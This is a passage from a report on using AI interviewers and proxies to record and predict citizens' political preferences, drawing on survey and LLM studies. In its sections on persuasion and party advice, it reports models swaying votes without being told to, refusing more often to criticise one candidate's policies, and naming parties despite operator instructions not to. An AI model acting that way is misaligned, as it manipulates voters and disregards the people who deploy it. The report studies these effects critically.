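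If 23% of people change their answer when asked a second time, that figure could come from two very different publics. In one, everybody leans towards an option and picks it about 87% of the time, so everyone has a preference worth collecting. In the other, 54% of people always give the same answer, while 46% have no preference and choose at random between the two options. Researchers can't tell these publics apart from two answers per person, but they could from ten, because about 24% of the first public would give the same answer all ten times, compared with 54% of the second. Freeder and colleagues cite research with four interviews per person that fits Converse's account better than the measurement-error account. An AI system in regular contact with a citizen could repeat its questions more often than any survey, if the citizen were willing to keep answering.

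An AI proxy could express a perfectly consistent view on behalf of a citizen who has none, so its consistency would not prove that the citizen holds that view. When Jenke and King had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, play 1,500 respondents who resembled the real ones, the simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than the real people did.

### Defending answers they had not given

An interviewer might try to weed out made-up answers by asking people for their reasons. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test how much such reasons reveal. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the others rated current political issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime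 and terrorism. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three of the answers. By then, a slip of paper had come away from the page, reversing the meaning of two of the three statements, so someone who had opposed surveillance would appear to have supported it.

Participants missed more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. More than half of all participants (53%) went on to defend at least one altered answer, arguing against their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed which side they were on. People who had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, noticed more often but still missed about a third. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

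People have good reason to trust a form they have just filled in, and some may have assumed they had misread the statement the first time. Hall and colleagues also suggest that the results may show flexibility on difficult questions, which is different from having no views. The experiment is better evidence that people can't reliably recognise their own recorded opinions than that they have none. It is also better evidence that a fluent justification doesn't show that someone held the view beforehand.

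That weakens the safeguard Schneier and Sanders suggest, in which a proxy shows its owner a guess and she corrects it if it's wrong. If people overlook a reversal of what they wrote minutes earlier, they may also approve a mistaken guess about their view of a bill they have never read. Their views could even change to match the guess. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on consciousness, cites evidence that switching people's survey answers durably changed their attitudes.

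### Trade-offs from repeated choices

The hospital voter might struggle to name a tax rate but find it easy to choose between two packages. Researchers use such choices in conjoint experiments, a method that began in market research. A computer puts together packages by picking each feature at random, for example:

| Feature | Package A | Package B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income tax | 1% | 3% |
| Wait for an operation | 12 months | 6 months |
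| Small schools | stay open | close |

Each person makes several choices, with new packages every time. Researchers can then compare how often people chose packages with a six-month wait and packages with a twelve-month wait. Differences in tax and schools even out because the computer picked those features independently. Suppose people choose packages with the shorter wait 20 percentage points more often, and each extra one per cent of income taken in tax makes a package 10 points less popular. Cutting the wait by six months is then worth about two per cent of income to them, although nobody stated that figure.

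Random errors do little harm to this estimate. If people pick the package they like less one time in eight, about 22% of them would give different answers if asked twice, close to what Jenke and King found. Every effect would shrink by a quarter, so effects of 20 and 10 would become 15 and 7.5, but their ratio would still be two.

In 2015, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto checked the method against real votes. Some Swiss towns had held referendums on whether individual immigrants could become citizens, and the researchers asked survey respondents to choose between similar applicants. Features such as country of origin affected the survey choices about as much as they had affected the referendums, so the respondents were probably not answering at random.

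These results describe groups, however. If half the public would pay four per cent for the shorter wait and the other half nothing, the estimate could again be about two per cent, which would be wrong for everyone. A single citizen might have to make dozens of choices before her own trade-off became clear. A system could ask her fewer questions by using the answers of similar people, but it would then be inferring part of her preference from theirs.

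### A citizen with no view on a zoning bill

Suppose a bill would allow four-storey apartment blocks within 500 metres of any railway station. A citizen who has never heard of the bill firmly believes that young families should be able to afford homes in her town, and just as firmly that residents should have a say in what gets built next door. These values conflict over the bill, and her opinion of it would also depend on facts she doesn't know, such as whether it would lower rents and whether her street is close enough to a station.

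An AI system might infer from her concern for young families that she would vote yes on the bill. It could store that as a prediction, but it should record her position on the bill as "no view." A faithful record would also contain her two values, how consistently she has expressed them and, if she knows, which matters more to her when they conflict. It would list the facts she would want to know and any conditions she has stated, such as supporting the bill if it lowered rents noticeably.

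To find out whether she has a disposition, someone could explain the bill to her on two occasions, with the arguments in a different order each time. If she reached the same conclusion twice, it would be reasonable to record that as her informed view. If she agreed with whichever argument came last, the right entry for her two answers would still be "no view". For ordinary surveys, Jenke and King recommend the simpler check of asking the most important question twice, according to PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026).

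Replacing "no view" with a guess could change the result of a vote. Suppose only 200 of 1,000 citizens have a settled view of the bill, and they oppose it by 120 to 80. If the system guesses how the other 800 would vote, and its guesses favour the bill by 440 to 360, the bill passes by 520 to 480. Random guesses would roughly cancel out in a large population, but a model's guesses may all lean the same way. Counting only the 200 could also misrepresent citizens as a whole, because the 200 may be mostly homeowners near stations, while the young families who would benefit may not have heard of the bill.

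### Which issues have preferences behind them

In Converse's survey, people's answers were most stable on school desegregation, fair treatment in employment and government job guarantees. They were less stable on foreign aid, and least stable on government's role in housing and electricity. Freeder and colleagues found that even people who didn't know where the parties stood had moderately stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. Jenke and King found that almost no one changed their answer when asked about gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question asking them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of environmental regulation. Part of that difference comes from having seven options, since a move from 4 to 5 counts as a change.

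People are therefore most likely to have settled preferences about familiar moral questions, groups they know and services they have used, and much less likely to have them about the technical means of achieving a goal. The hospital voter knows that a year is too long to wait for an operation, and probably has a rough limit on what she would pay, which a careful system would record as a range. She is unlikely to have a view on how hospitals should buy their equipment. Schneier and Sanders concede that citizens can't form opinions on most of what government does, which limits how much a legislature of proxies could learn from the citizens it represents.

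Voters may also lack the opinions that ballots are meant to record, though this is less of a problem in elections than on ballot questions. Party loyalty was more stable than any policy view in Converse's survey, so many people already have a preference to express in an election. Even so, Jenke and King estimate from a 1948 survey that between 11% and 33% of people reported a different vote choice a month later, although some may have had good reason to switch. Made-up answers are more likely on a ballot question, which concerns a single and often technical policy. But a campaign gives voters weeks to form an opinion, and those who don't can leave the question blank, as many Californians did in 1990. An AI system that covered hundreds of issues would have to deal with missing opinions far more often, and few of those issues would get a campaign.

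## Asking by conversation instead of by ballot

Voters all answer the same question on a ballot and can choose only from the printed answers. In an interview, the interviewer can respond to what a person says and ask why. Social scientists have long used interviews to study views too complicated for a questionnaire, but paying people to interview every citizen would be too expensive. An LLM can hold thousands of conversations at once, and do so cheaply.

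### An interview in five steps

Suppose a government is considering a tax rise to shorten hospital waits, and an AI interviewer asks the hospital voter about it. It starts with an open question, such as what she thinks of her local hospital. When she replies that people wait too long, it asks for her reasons and an example, and she describes the months she spent waiting for an operation.

Nearly everyone would like shorter waits, so the interviewer next poses a trade-off, asking whether she would pay 400 dollars more in tax each year to cut the wait from twelve months to six. After a few questions of this kind, it writes a summary saying that she would pay between 400 and 500 dollars a year. She corrects the summary to say that she would pay that much only if the law reserved the money for hospitals.

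*Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) provides instructions for an LLM to conduct most of such an interview. The model must ask one question at a time, seek concrete events instead of generalisations, and find out where the respondent's views come from. It must never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme". Before finishing, it asks whether the respondent wants to discuss anything else and has her rate, from 1 to 4, how well the interview captured her views.

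Asking someone to make a forced trade-off breaks the rule against suggesting answers, because the question has to include a price. An interviewer that never mentions a figure will learn why the hospital voter cares about waiting times, but probably not how much she would pay. It makes sense to ask the open questions first, before any figure can influence her.

### Choosing the next question

Suppose the interviewer has established only that she would pay between 0 and 800 dollars a year, and it treats each 100-dollar range as equally likely. The most useful question is the one with the least predictable answer. If it asks whether she would pay 400 dollars, yes and no are equally likely, so the answer conveys one bit of information and rules out half the ranges. If it asks about 100 dollars, the chance of a yes is seven in eight, so the answer conveys only about half a bit on average. An adaptive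 system compares possible questions this way before each turn and asks the one with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

If her real limit is 450 dollars, or one per cent of an income of 45,000, the interview goes as follows.

| Would you pay... | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 400 dollars? | yes | 400 to 800 |
| 600 dollars? | no | 400 to 600 |
| 500 dollars? | no | 400 to 500 |

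Starting at 100 dollars and going up in steps of 100 until she refused would have taken five questions instead of three. The system can save more time by using earlier respondents' answers. If half of them refused to pay 200 dollars, the best first question is about 200, not 400. This shortens the interview for typical citizens, but people with unusual views then need more questions, and a system that stops early will estimate their preferences least accurately.

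The method also relies on consistent answers. Suppose she gives the wrong answer one time in eight, roughly the rate that would explain Jenke and King's results. All three answers would then be right only about two-thirds of the time, and a mistake on the first would permanently place her below 400 dollars. A more careful system keeps a probability for every range instead of ruling any out. After her first yes, it would assign the upper half a probability of seven in eight, which later answers could raise or lower. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combines this kind of reasoning with an LLM.

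If she has no settled limit, she may take the first figure as a hint about what is reasonable. Designers could check for this by starting each person at a randomly chosen figure. If people who started at 600 dollars ended up with higher limits than those who started at 200, the interviewer's first figure influenced their answers.

Even three perfect answers would miss her condition about ring-fencing. She might pay 450 dollars if the money went to hospitals but only 100 if it went into the general budget, so "400 to 500" could be right or badly wrong depending on how the government wrote the law. An open question about what would change her mind lets her mention this, and the interviewer can then repeat the yes-or-no questions without the ring-fence. A questionnaire could also cover both cases, but only if its designer thought of ring-fencing beforehand.

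### What interviewers learn

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of such questioning, which it calls generative active task elicitation. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, questioned people for up to five minutes and afterwards predicted their answers to new questions. The questions covered which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Of the 388 participants, some instead described their preferences in a paragraph or labelled examples.

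GPT-4 predicted people's preferences better after questioning them than after reading paragraphs they had written in six of ten comparisons. Its yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could have been chance. People also generally found answering these questions less tiring than writing. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", so some people evidently describe their own rules badly. The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions but did not calculate which would be most informative. They tested no political subjects.

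Geiecke and Jaravel randomly assigned 466 Americans to an AI interview or an ordinary text box and asked what made their lives meaningful, a subject chosen for its difficulty. People wrote an average of 460 words in the interviews and 190 in the text boxes. Two doctoral students in sociology compared 20 interviews with 20 text-box answers of similar rank in length. They found the interview more informative in 30 of their 40 judgements and the text-box answer more informative in one.

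AI interviewers also do reasonably well against human ones. In another test by Geiecke and Jaravel, sociologists graded transcripts from 1 to 5 against what an expert could have achieved in a written chat. AI interviewers scored 3.2 by text and 3.9 by voice, while humans scored 2.8 by text and 3.6 face to face. When the standard was an expert interviewing in person, face-to-face human interviewers scored higher than AI voice interviewers, 3.6 to 3.4. Each kind of interview received only 15 to 17 grades, so most of these gaps could be due to chance.

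In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by a human or an AI about seeking help with their studies. Both kinds of interview used the same chat window and main questions. The AI obtained about 65% more text per interview, mainly because it asked more than twice as many questions. Raters found its interviews no less specific, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The AI was a small model on the researchers' own servers, so a public body could run something similar without sending citizens' political views to an AI company.

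More text doesn't necessarily contain more preferences. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence on politics. People in Germany discussed migration with an AI interviewer for about ten minutes, then answered all the migration questions from a standard election survey. On an 11-point scale (higher numbers meant tighter limits on immigration), supporters of the Social Democrats averaged 5.2 and those of the liberal Free Democrats about 6.5. But 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said on the topic concerned social cohesion, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. A government looking for a compromise would learn more from these concerns than from two similar scores.

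The interviews uncovered limited reasoning. Among each party's supporters, about half of the points people made were plain claims or judgements, and only 12% to 21% explained causes. Migration was also a favourable subject, since most Germans have something to say about it. Wuttke and colleagues leave open whether interviews would work as well on technical issues that few people think about.

Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 422 French voters a week before the 2024 legislative election. Specific policies on issues they cared about attracted these voters more than their party's general ideology did. If people explained their own motives correctly, counting votes by party left out much of what they were voting for.

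### Whether the record is accurate

In the study about meaning in life, people rated the interview an average of 3.58 out of 4 for capturing their views, while those who used text boxes rated their own writing 3.45. Most of the Germans also thought the conversation captured their individual views better than the questionnaire did. But respondents' satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy, as the reversed answers in the Swedish park showed.

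Checking an interview against later behaviour would be more convincing. Geiecke and Jaravel describe research by Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland in which people's conversations with an AI about investing in shares predicted their choices in a survey eight months later. Wuttke and colleagues studied each person only once, so they could not check whether the reasons people gave for their views on migration matched how they later voted.

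### Who finishes the interview

Wuttke and colleagues began with 1,039 people and could analyse only 571 of them, or 55%. They could not match interviews to questionnaires for about a quarter of the people because respondents had to type in an identification number by hand, a problem that is easy to fix. Many others left early or gave fewer than five replies, especially those told to speak instead of type.

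When people could choose between typing and speaking, 249 of 346 typed, although typing was harder work. Those who typed wrote about 300 words on average, compared with about 609 for those who spoke, and their answers became shorter after roughly the tenth exchange. Many of those who typed found the interview more engaging than the ordinary questionnaire but said they would prefer the questionnaire next time. Those who chose to speak strongly preferred the interview.

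All these respondents belonged to online survey panels, so they were already used to answering questions on a screen. A public system would also have to reach people who rarely use computers, dislike talking to machines or have little time. If they didn't take part, the results would leave out their preferences, however detailed the answers from everyone else. Adaptive questioning can't correct for this, because it only changes what participants are asked.

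Changing the model can also change the interview. OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before Wuttke and colleagues began, and they tried it in place of GPT-4o. With the same instructions, GPT-5 asked too many follow-up questions and let the conversation drift, so they went back to GPT-4o. If a government interviewed half its citizens before such an update and half after it, it could mistake a difference between models for a change in public opinion.

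### Whether asking changes the answer

In Geiecke and Jaravel's study, 52% of the Americans interviewed by an AI said afterwards that they could clearly identify what gave their lives meaning, compared with 41% of those who had used text boxes. Because the researchers assigned people to the two formats at random, the interview probably caused the difference. It may have helped people recognise views they already had, or given them a neat story that they then believed.

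AI can change political opinions when someone tells it to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the typical conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

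The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, while tailoring the conversation to the person added less than one point in total. More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, checkers rated 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

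*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments run during three national election campaigns, in the United States in 2024 and in Canada and Poland in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. These conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. They also found an effect on a Massachusetts ballot question about psychedelic drugs. Across the experiments, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might be different in a real campaign.

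AI persuasion can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied 14,779 British adults and measured actions such as signing a real petition with a name and email address.

An interviewer that nobody has told to persuade should have less influence. If models persuade mostly through factual claims, a model that only asks questions has few means of persuading. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, models told to use deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. But once the hospital voter asks whether the tax would shorten waits, the interviewer has to choose which factual claims to make.

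Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) found in *Hidden Persuaders* that an LLM can change people's votes without being told to persuade them. Of the 935 registered US voters they recruited, 695 discussed the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump with an LLM for five exchanges. Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, as if about two voters in every hundred had switched sides. The researchers could not determine what caused the shift, but the models weren't neutral. In a separate test, 18 models refused to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 36% of the time and of Trump's only 17% of the time. The models in the experiment discussed policies instead of interviewing voters, so the result is most relevant to an interviewer that also explains the issues.

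A different risk is that AI could influence people's opinions when it writes the summary. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested words favouring one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later found similar shifts on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote didn't reduce its effect.

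These researchers made their assistants biased on purpose, so the size of the effects is weak evidence of how much a carefully designed interviewer would sway people. But a draft summary also gives a citizen wording to adopt. "Supports higher taxes to fund hospitals" and "would accept a limited tax rise under strict conditions" could both describe the hospital voter, and the one she approved might affect how she came to see herself.

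Li and colleagues looked for such an influence and found none. People who had talked to GPT-4 answered the test questions much like people who had only written a paragraph. But with 20 to 30 people per method on each subject, the researchers would probably have missed a ten-point shift on any single question.

A small shift could still decide a close vote, since moving two people in a hundred turns 49% support into 51%. A hundred human interviewers have different habits, some of which push answers in opposite directions, but if one model interviews the whole country, any slant it has pushes everyone the same way. This also makes the model attractive to an operator who wants a particular result.

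### Keeping the interviewer neutral

Guven and colleagues had researchers write all the main questions and allowed the AI only to rephrase them, skip those that a respondent had already answered and add follow-ups. The main questions can therefore be checked for bias before anyone answers them, although the AI could still ask a slanted follow-up. The same approach could work for background information. Supporters and opponents of the hospital tax could agree on a short briefing, and the interviewer could refer the hospital voter to it instead of writing its own explanation.

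Wuttke and colleagues instructed their model to stay neutral, had research assistants test it by playing difficult respondents, and gave participants a way to report offensive or inappropriate behaviour. Fewer than 1% reported any. This suggests the model was rarely offensive, but bias could have gone unreported, since most people who used the slanted writing assistants never noticed the slant.

Citizens also need a way to check the summary. Reboot Democracy proposes that systems governments use to listen to the public should stay faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace conclusions to the original evidence, and let the people represented challenge those conclusions. The hospital voter's summary could show each line beside the words it came from. She could then compare the summary with her own sentence about ring-fencing, instead of judging whether a fluent paragraph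 sounded like her.

None of these measures would show whether the interviewer was still shifting opinions. To test this, a government could randomly give some citizens a plain questionnaire and the rest an interview followed by the same questionnaire. Wuttke and colleagues recommend varying the order because the interview always came first in their study and may have influenced the later answers. Reliably detecting a shift of two percentage points would take about 10,000 people in each group, far more than any of these interview studies had but not many for a national system.

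If the groups differed, the government would still have to work out why. A good interview should make some people think again, so Collins's worry about the line between helping someone face a contradiction and talking her into a new opinion applies here. Some designers use AI to help people reflect before a group discussion. To help distinguish reflection from persuasion, the government could randomly assign citizens to interviewers built on different models. If people changed their minds in the same direction whichever interviewer they had, they might have thought harder about the question, but if the direction depended on the interviewer, the answers should not count as the citizens' own.

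## Predicting how a citizen would vote on questions never put to them

An AI interviewer could ask the hospital voter about one tax rise, but not about each of the more than 9,000 bills that Hidalgo counted in a single term of the US Congress. A proxy would have to predict most of her votes from the information it had about her.

### From a record to a predicted vote

Suppose her record states that she would pay one per cent more tax for shorter hospital waits if the law reserved the money for hospitals, and that she opposes closing small schools. A new bill would close three village clinics and use the savings to expand a regional hospital. The proxy gives an LLM her record and the text of the bill and asks how likely she is to support it. Her impatience with waiting lists counts in favour of the bill, but someone who wants to keep small schools may want to keep small clinics too. The model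 might predict a no, with a confidence of 60%. (Generative social choice uses similar predictions to estimate how people would rate a drafted statement.)

The proxy then compares its confidence with a threshold set by the citizen. If she has told it to vote only when it is at least 90% sure, it asks her whenever it is less sure than that. The table shows how this might work for a proxy facing 100 bills.

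| Proxy's confidence | Number of bills | Expected wrong votes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 2 |
| 80% | 30 | 6 |
| 60% | 30 | 12 |

A proxy that voted on all 100 bills would get 20 wrong. With a threshold of 75%, it would ask her about 30 bills and get 8 of the other 70 wrong. With a threshold of 90%, it would ask about 60 and get only 2 wrong, but answering would take much of the time the proxy was supposed to save her.

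These figures assume that the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. If it were right on only 80% of those 40 bills, it would cast 8 wrong votes instead of 2, without asking her about any of them. To catch such overconfidence, the proxy would occasionally have to ask her about bills on which it was confident enough to vote without asking.

### A test with Brazilian volunteers

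The Brazilian experiment in Gudiño-Rosero's thesis first appeared in a journal article by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*. It used data from Brazucracia, a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The site showed volunteers random pairs of proposals and asked which they preferred, drawing on 67 proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, the left-wing Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs.

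The researchers fine-tuned six LLMs, adjusting part of each model by training it on the choices of half the participants. A model might learn, for instance, that a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro preferred curbing tax evasion to more privatisation. Each model then predicted the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The main test therefore measured how well the models could predict strangers' choices from a short profile, not how well they could extrapolate from a citizen's own earlier answers, as a proxy would.

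LLaMA-2 predicted votes correctly 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Gudiño and colleagues summarised these results as 69% to 76% in an early version of their paper. The published version keeps the same four scores and adds LLaMA-3 and Gemma. All six models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

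Gudiño and colleagues also compared the models with a harder benchmark than a coin toss, the "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. Splitting the choices by the participant's leaning and the candidate whose proposal was involved gave four comparisons for each of the six models, and the models beat the rule in 21 of these 24. When left-wing participants considered Lula's proposals, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. The models also predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction. So even a short profile helped to predict some of the preferences that a party vote leaves out.

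All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. These gaps remained even after the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the make-up of the sample doesn't fully explain them. Three models were slightly better at predicting younger people, but neither men nor women were consistently easier to predict. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a prediction, and in some cases the models gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time.

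The models did better at estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers measured each proposal's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Win rates from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. When a model trained on that sample predicted the choices of another fifth of the participants, the figure rose to about 75%. With a starting sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. These figures describe only the 267 volunteers, and predictions from their answers cannot show how they differed from Brazilians who never visited the site.

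### Adding a person's own words

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave the model much more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also completed surveys twice, two weeks apart. In the study's latest version, Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's current models, imitated each person in answering questions from the General Social Survey, without seeing that person's own answers to them. The researchers removed questions that largely repeated the interview.

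| Method of prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographics added only one percentage point to the score for giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency. An earlier version of the study reported 85%, which was the model's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. By the same measure, always giving the most common answer would now score 75%.

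In theory, a proxy could predict a citizen's answers better than her own retest does, because a mistake in either of her two answers spoils the retest, while only a mistake in the first would spoil a prediction based on her real preference. No method in the study reached the retest's 79.5%. The best, at 75.2%, was a smaller model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions. A much simpler statistical method that also learned from other people's answers scored 72.6%, almost the same as Claude. Unlike that method, an LLM can make a prediction about a question nobody has answered yet, such as a vote on a new bill.

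A shorter interview would probably be enough. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews directly contained the answers to about one question in ten and provided a basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

The simulated people's attitudes also matched their general ideology too closely. Among the real participants, the average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26. In simulations from demographics it was 0.57, and with the interview and survey it was still 0.38. An electorate of such proxies would look more neatly divided into left and right than the citizens it represented, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to recover the views that party labels miss.

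The extra information didn't help the model predict people's choices in five games played for real money, such as how much to share with another player. Its predictions were no better than guessing the average every time. People's accounts of themselves may therefore be a poor guide to what they would actually give up, for example to pay a hospital tax.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar subjects

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether a detailed record of a person helps predict their answers to questions unlike those in the record. They built digital twins from Americans' answers to more than 500 questions, most of them about personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the same people, on subjects from political donations to hiring algorithms, and put the same questions to the twins.

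On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. Simulations that used only demographics scored 0.746, a generic model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers barely improved the predictions.

They helped somewhat more in showing how people differed from one another. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. If two people would pay one per cent and three per cent more tax, a model that predicts two per cent for both is off by one point each time. Predictions of two and four per cent would be off by just as much, but they would correctly show who would pay more. That might help a researcher, but a proxy voting on a two per cent tax would still wrongly vote yes for the first person.

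The correlations were lower for political questions. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. Some errors consistently leaned in one direction. For example, the twins' answers showed more support for paying taxes to improve health care for everyone than the answers of the people they modeled, so a poll of twins could show a hospital tax passing when those people would reject it. Most of the results came from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, but Peng and colleagues also tried others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall.

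The more encouraging results from Park and colleagues are probably due partly to a newer model, but also to a closer match between the record and the questions. Their survey data included political and social attitudes, and the model had to predict other attitudes of the same kind. A person's views on schools and hospitals may be much more useful than a personality test for predicting how she would vote on a clinic. A proxy would therefore be least reliable on a new issue, such as an unfamiliar technology, that isn't closely related to anything in her record.

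### Why average accuracy doesn't settle a vote

Suppose 52 out of every 100 citizens support the hospital tax, and a system predicts each person's vote with 75% accuracy. It correctly identifies 39 of the 52 supporters and wrongly counts 12 of the 48 opponents as supporters. Predicted support is 51%, so the tax still passes.

Now suppose the system is right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents. It identifies about 36 supporters and counts about 10 opponents as supporters, so it predicts 46% support and the tax fails.

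| Accuracy for supporters | Accuracy for opponents | Average accuracy | Predicted support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 51% |
| 70% | 80% | 74.8% | 46% |

If a model predicts each citizen's vote with accuracy *a* for supporters and *b* for opponents, and the true share of supporters is *s*, predicted support is *sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*). When *a* and *b* are equal and above one half, errors bring the result closer to 50% but can't reverse the majority in a large population. They can still change the outcome if the law requires more than a simple majority. With 75% accuracy for both groups, true support of 65% would appear as 57.5% and miss a 60% threshold.

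A model can predict one side's votes less accurately than the other's without being politically biased. For example, supporters of a tax might only slightly prefer it, while opponents strongly dislike it. A small random error in the model's estimate of each person's views would then make it predict the wrong vote for many supporters but few opponents.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested whether two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, could predict how respondents to a long-running American survey had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. Each prediction used the respondent's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. About 85% of the predictions were right, but the predicted vote shares within some demographic groups were off by 10 percentage points or more.

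Asking the model several times and taking its most frequent answer didn't help, because it tended to repeat the same mistake. Telling the model to be fair could double a group's error. Leaving some information out of the profiles worked better, but the effects were hard to predict. Removing gender cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama, but removing race raised the average error across racial groups by more than 40%. Neither change made individual predictions less accurate, so a government that monitored only overall accuracy would have missed both effects.

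A more reliable remedy is to ask a random sample of citizens how they would vote. In the example where predicted support was 46%, the sample would show that about 79% of predicted supporters and about 29% of predicted opponents were actually supporters. Applying these shares to the whole population gives 0.46 × 79% + 0.54 × 29%, or about 52%.

This corrects the total but not the individual votes, so a supporter whose proxy voted no would still be misrepresented. It also requires putting each question to a sample of citizens. At this level of accuracy, combining a sample of 1,000 with predictions for everyone would be only about as precise as an ordinary poll of 1,330.

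### Party advice from three answers

An adviser that recommends a party also has to extrapolate from a few stated views to a whole programme. Voting advice applications such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat have done this for years, using published formulas to compare a user's answers with the parties' positions. Chatbots now offer similar advice and may reach people who would never look for a special website. OpenAI said before the 2024 US election that it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, but *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) found that the models it tested usually named a party when pressed.

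Researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Each person had stated a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Gemini then recommended a party to each person.

For comparison, the researchers used a simple formula with party positions from a survey of political experts. It multiplies the distance between the voter and a party on each issue by the importance the voter gives that issue, then adds up the results. The party with the lowest total is the best match. If a voter stands at 9 on immigration and rates the issue 5, a party at 6 gets 15 points on that issue and a party at 8 gets 5.

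By this measure, just over half the voters would have been closer to the party Gemini recommended than to the one they had chosen. About a third had already chosen the recommended party, and for about 12% the recommendation was worse than their own choice. People with little education or little interest in politics gained the most. Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters.

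The remaining disagreements did not cancel out. Gemini recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to about 19%, and just under 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. The gap between the AfD's vote share and the formula's 19% isn't evidence of bias in Gemini, because people also choose parties for reasons that three issues don't capture. The ten-point gap between the formula and Gemini is more troubling, because both had the same information about each voter. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with one of two parties on the right that are more moderate.

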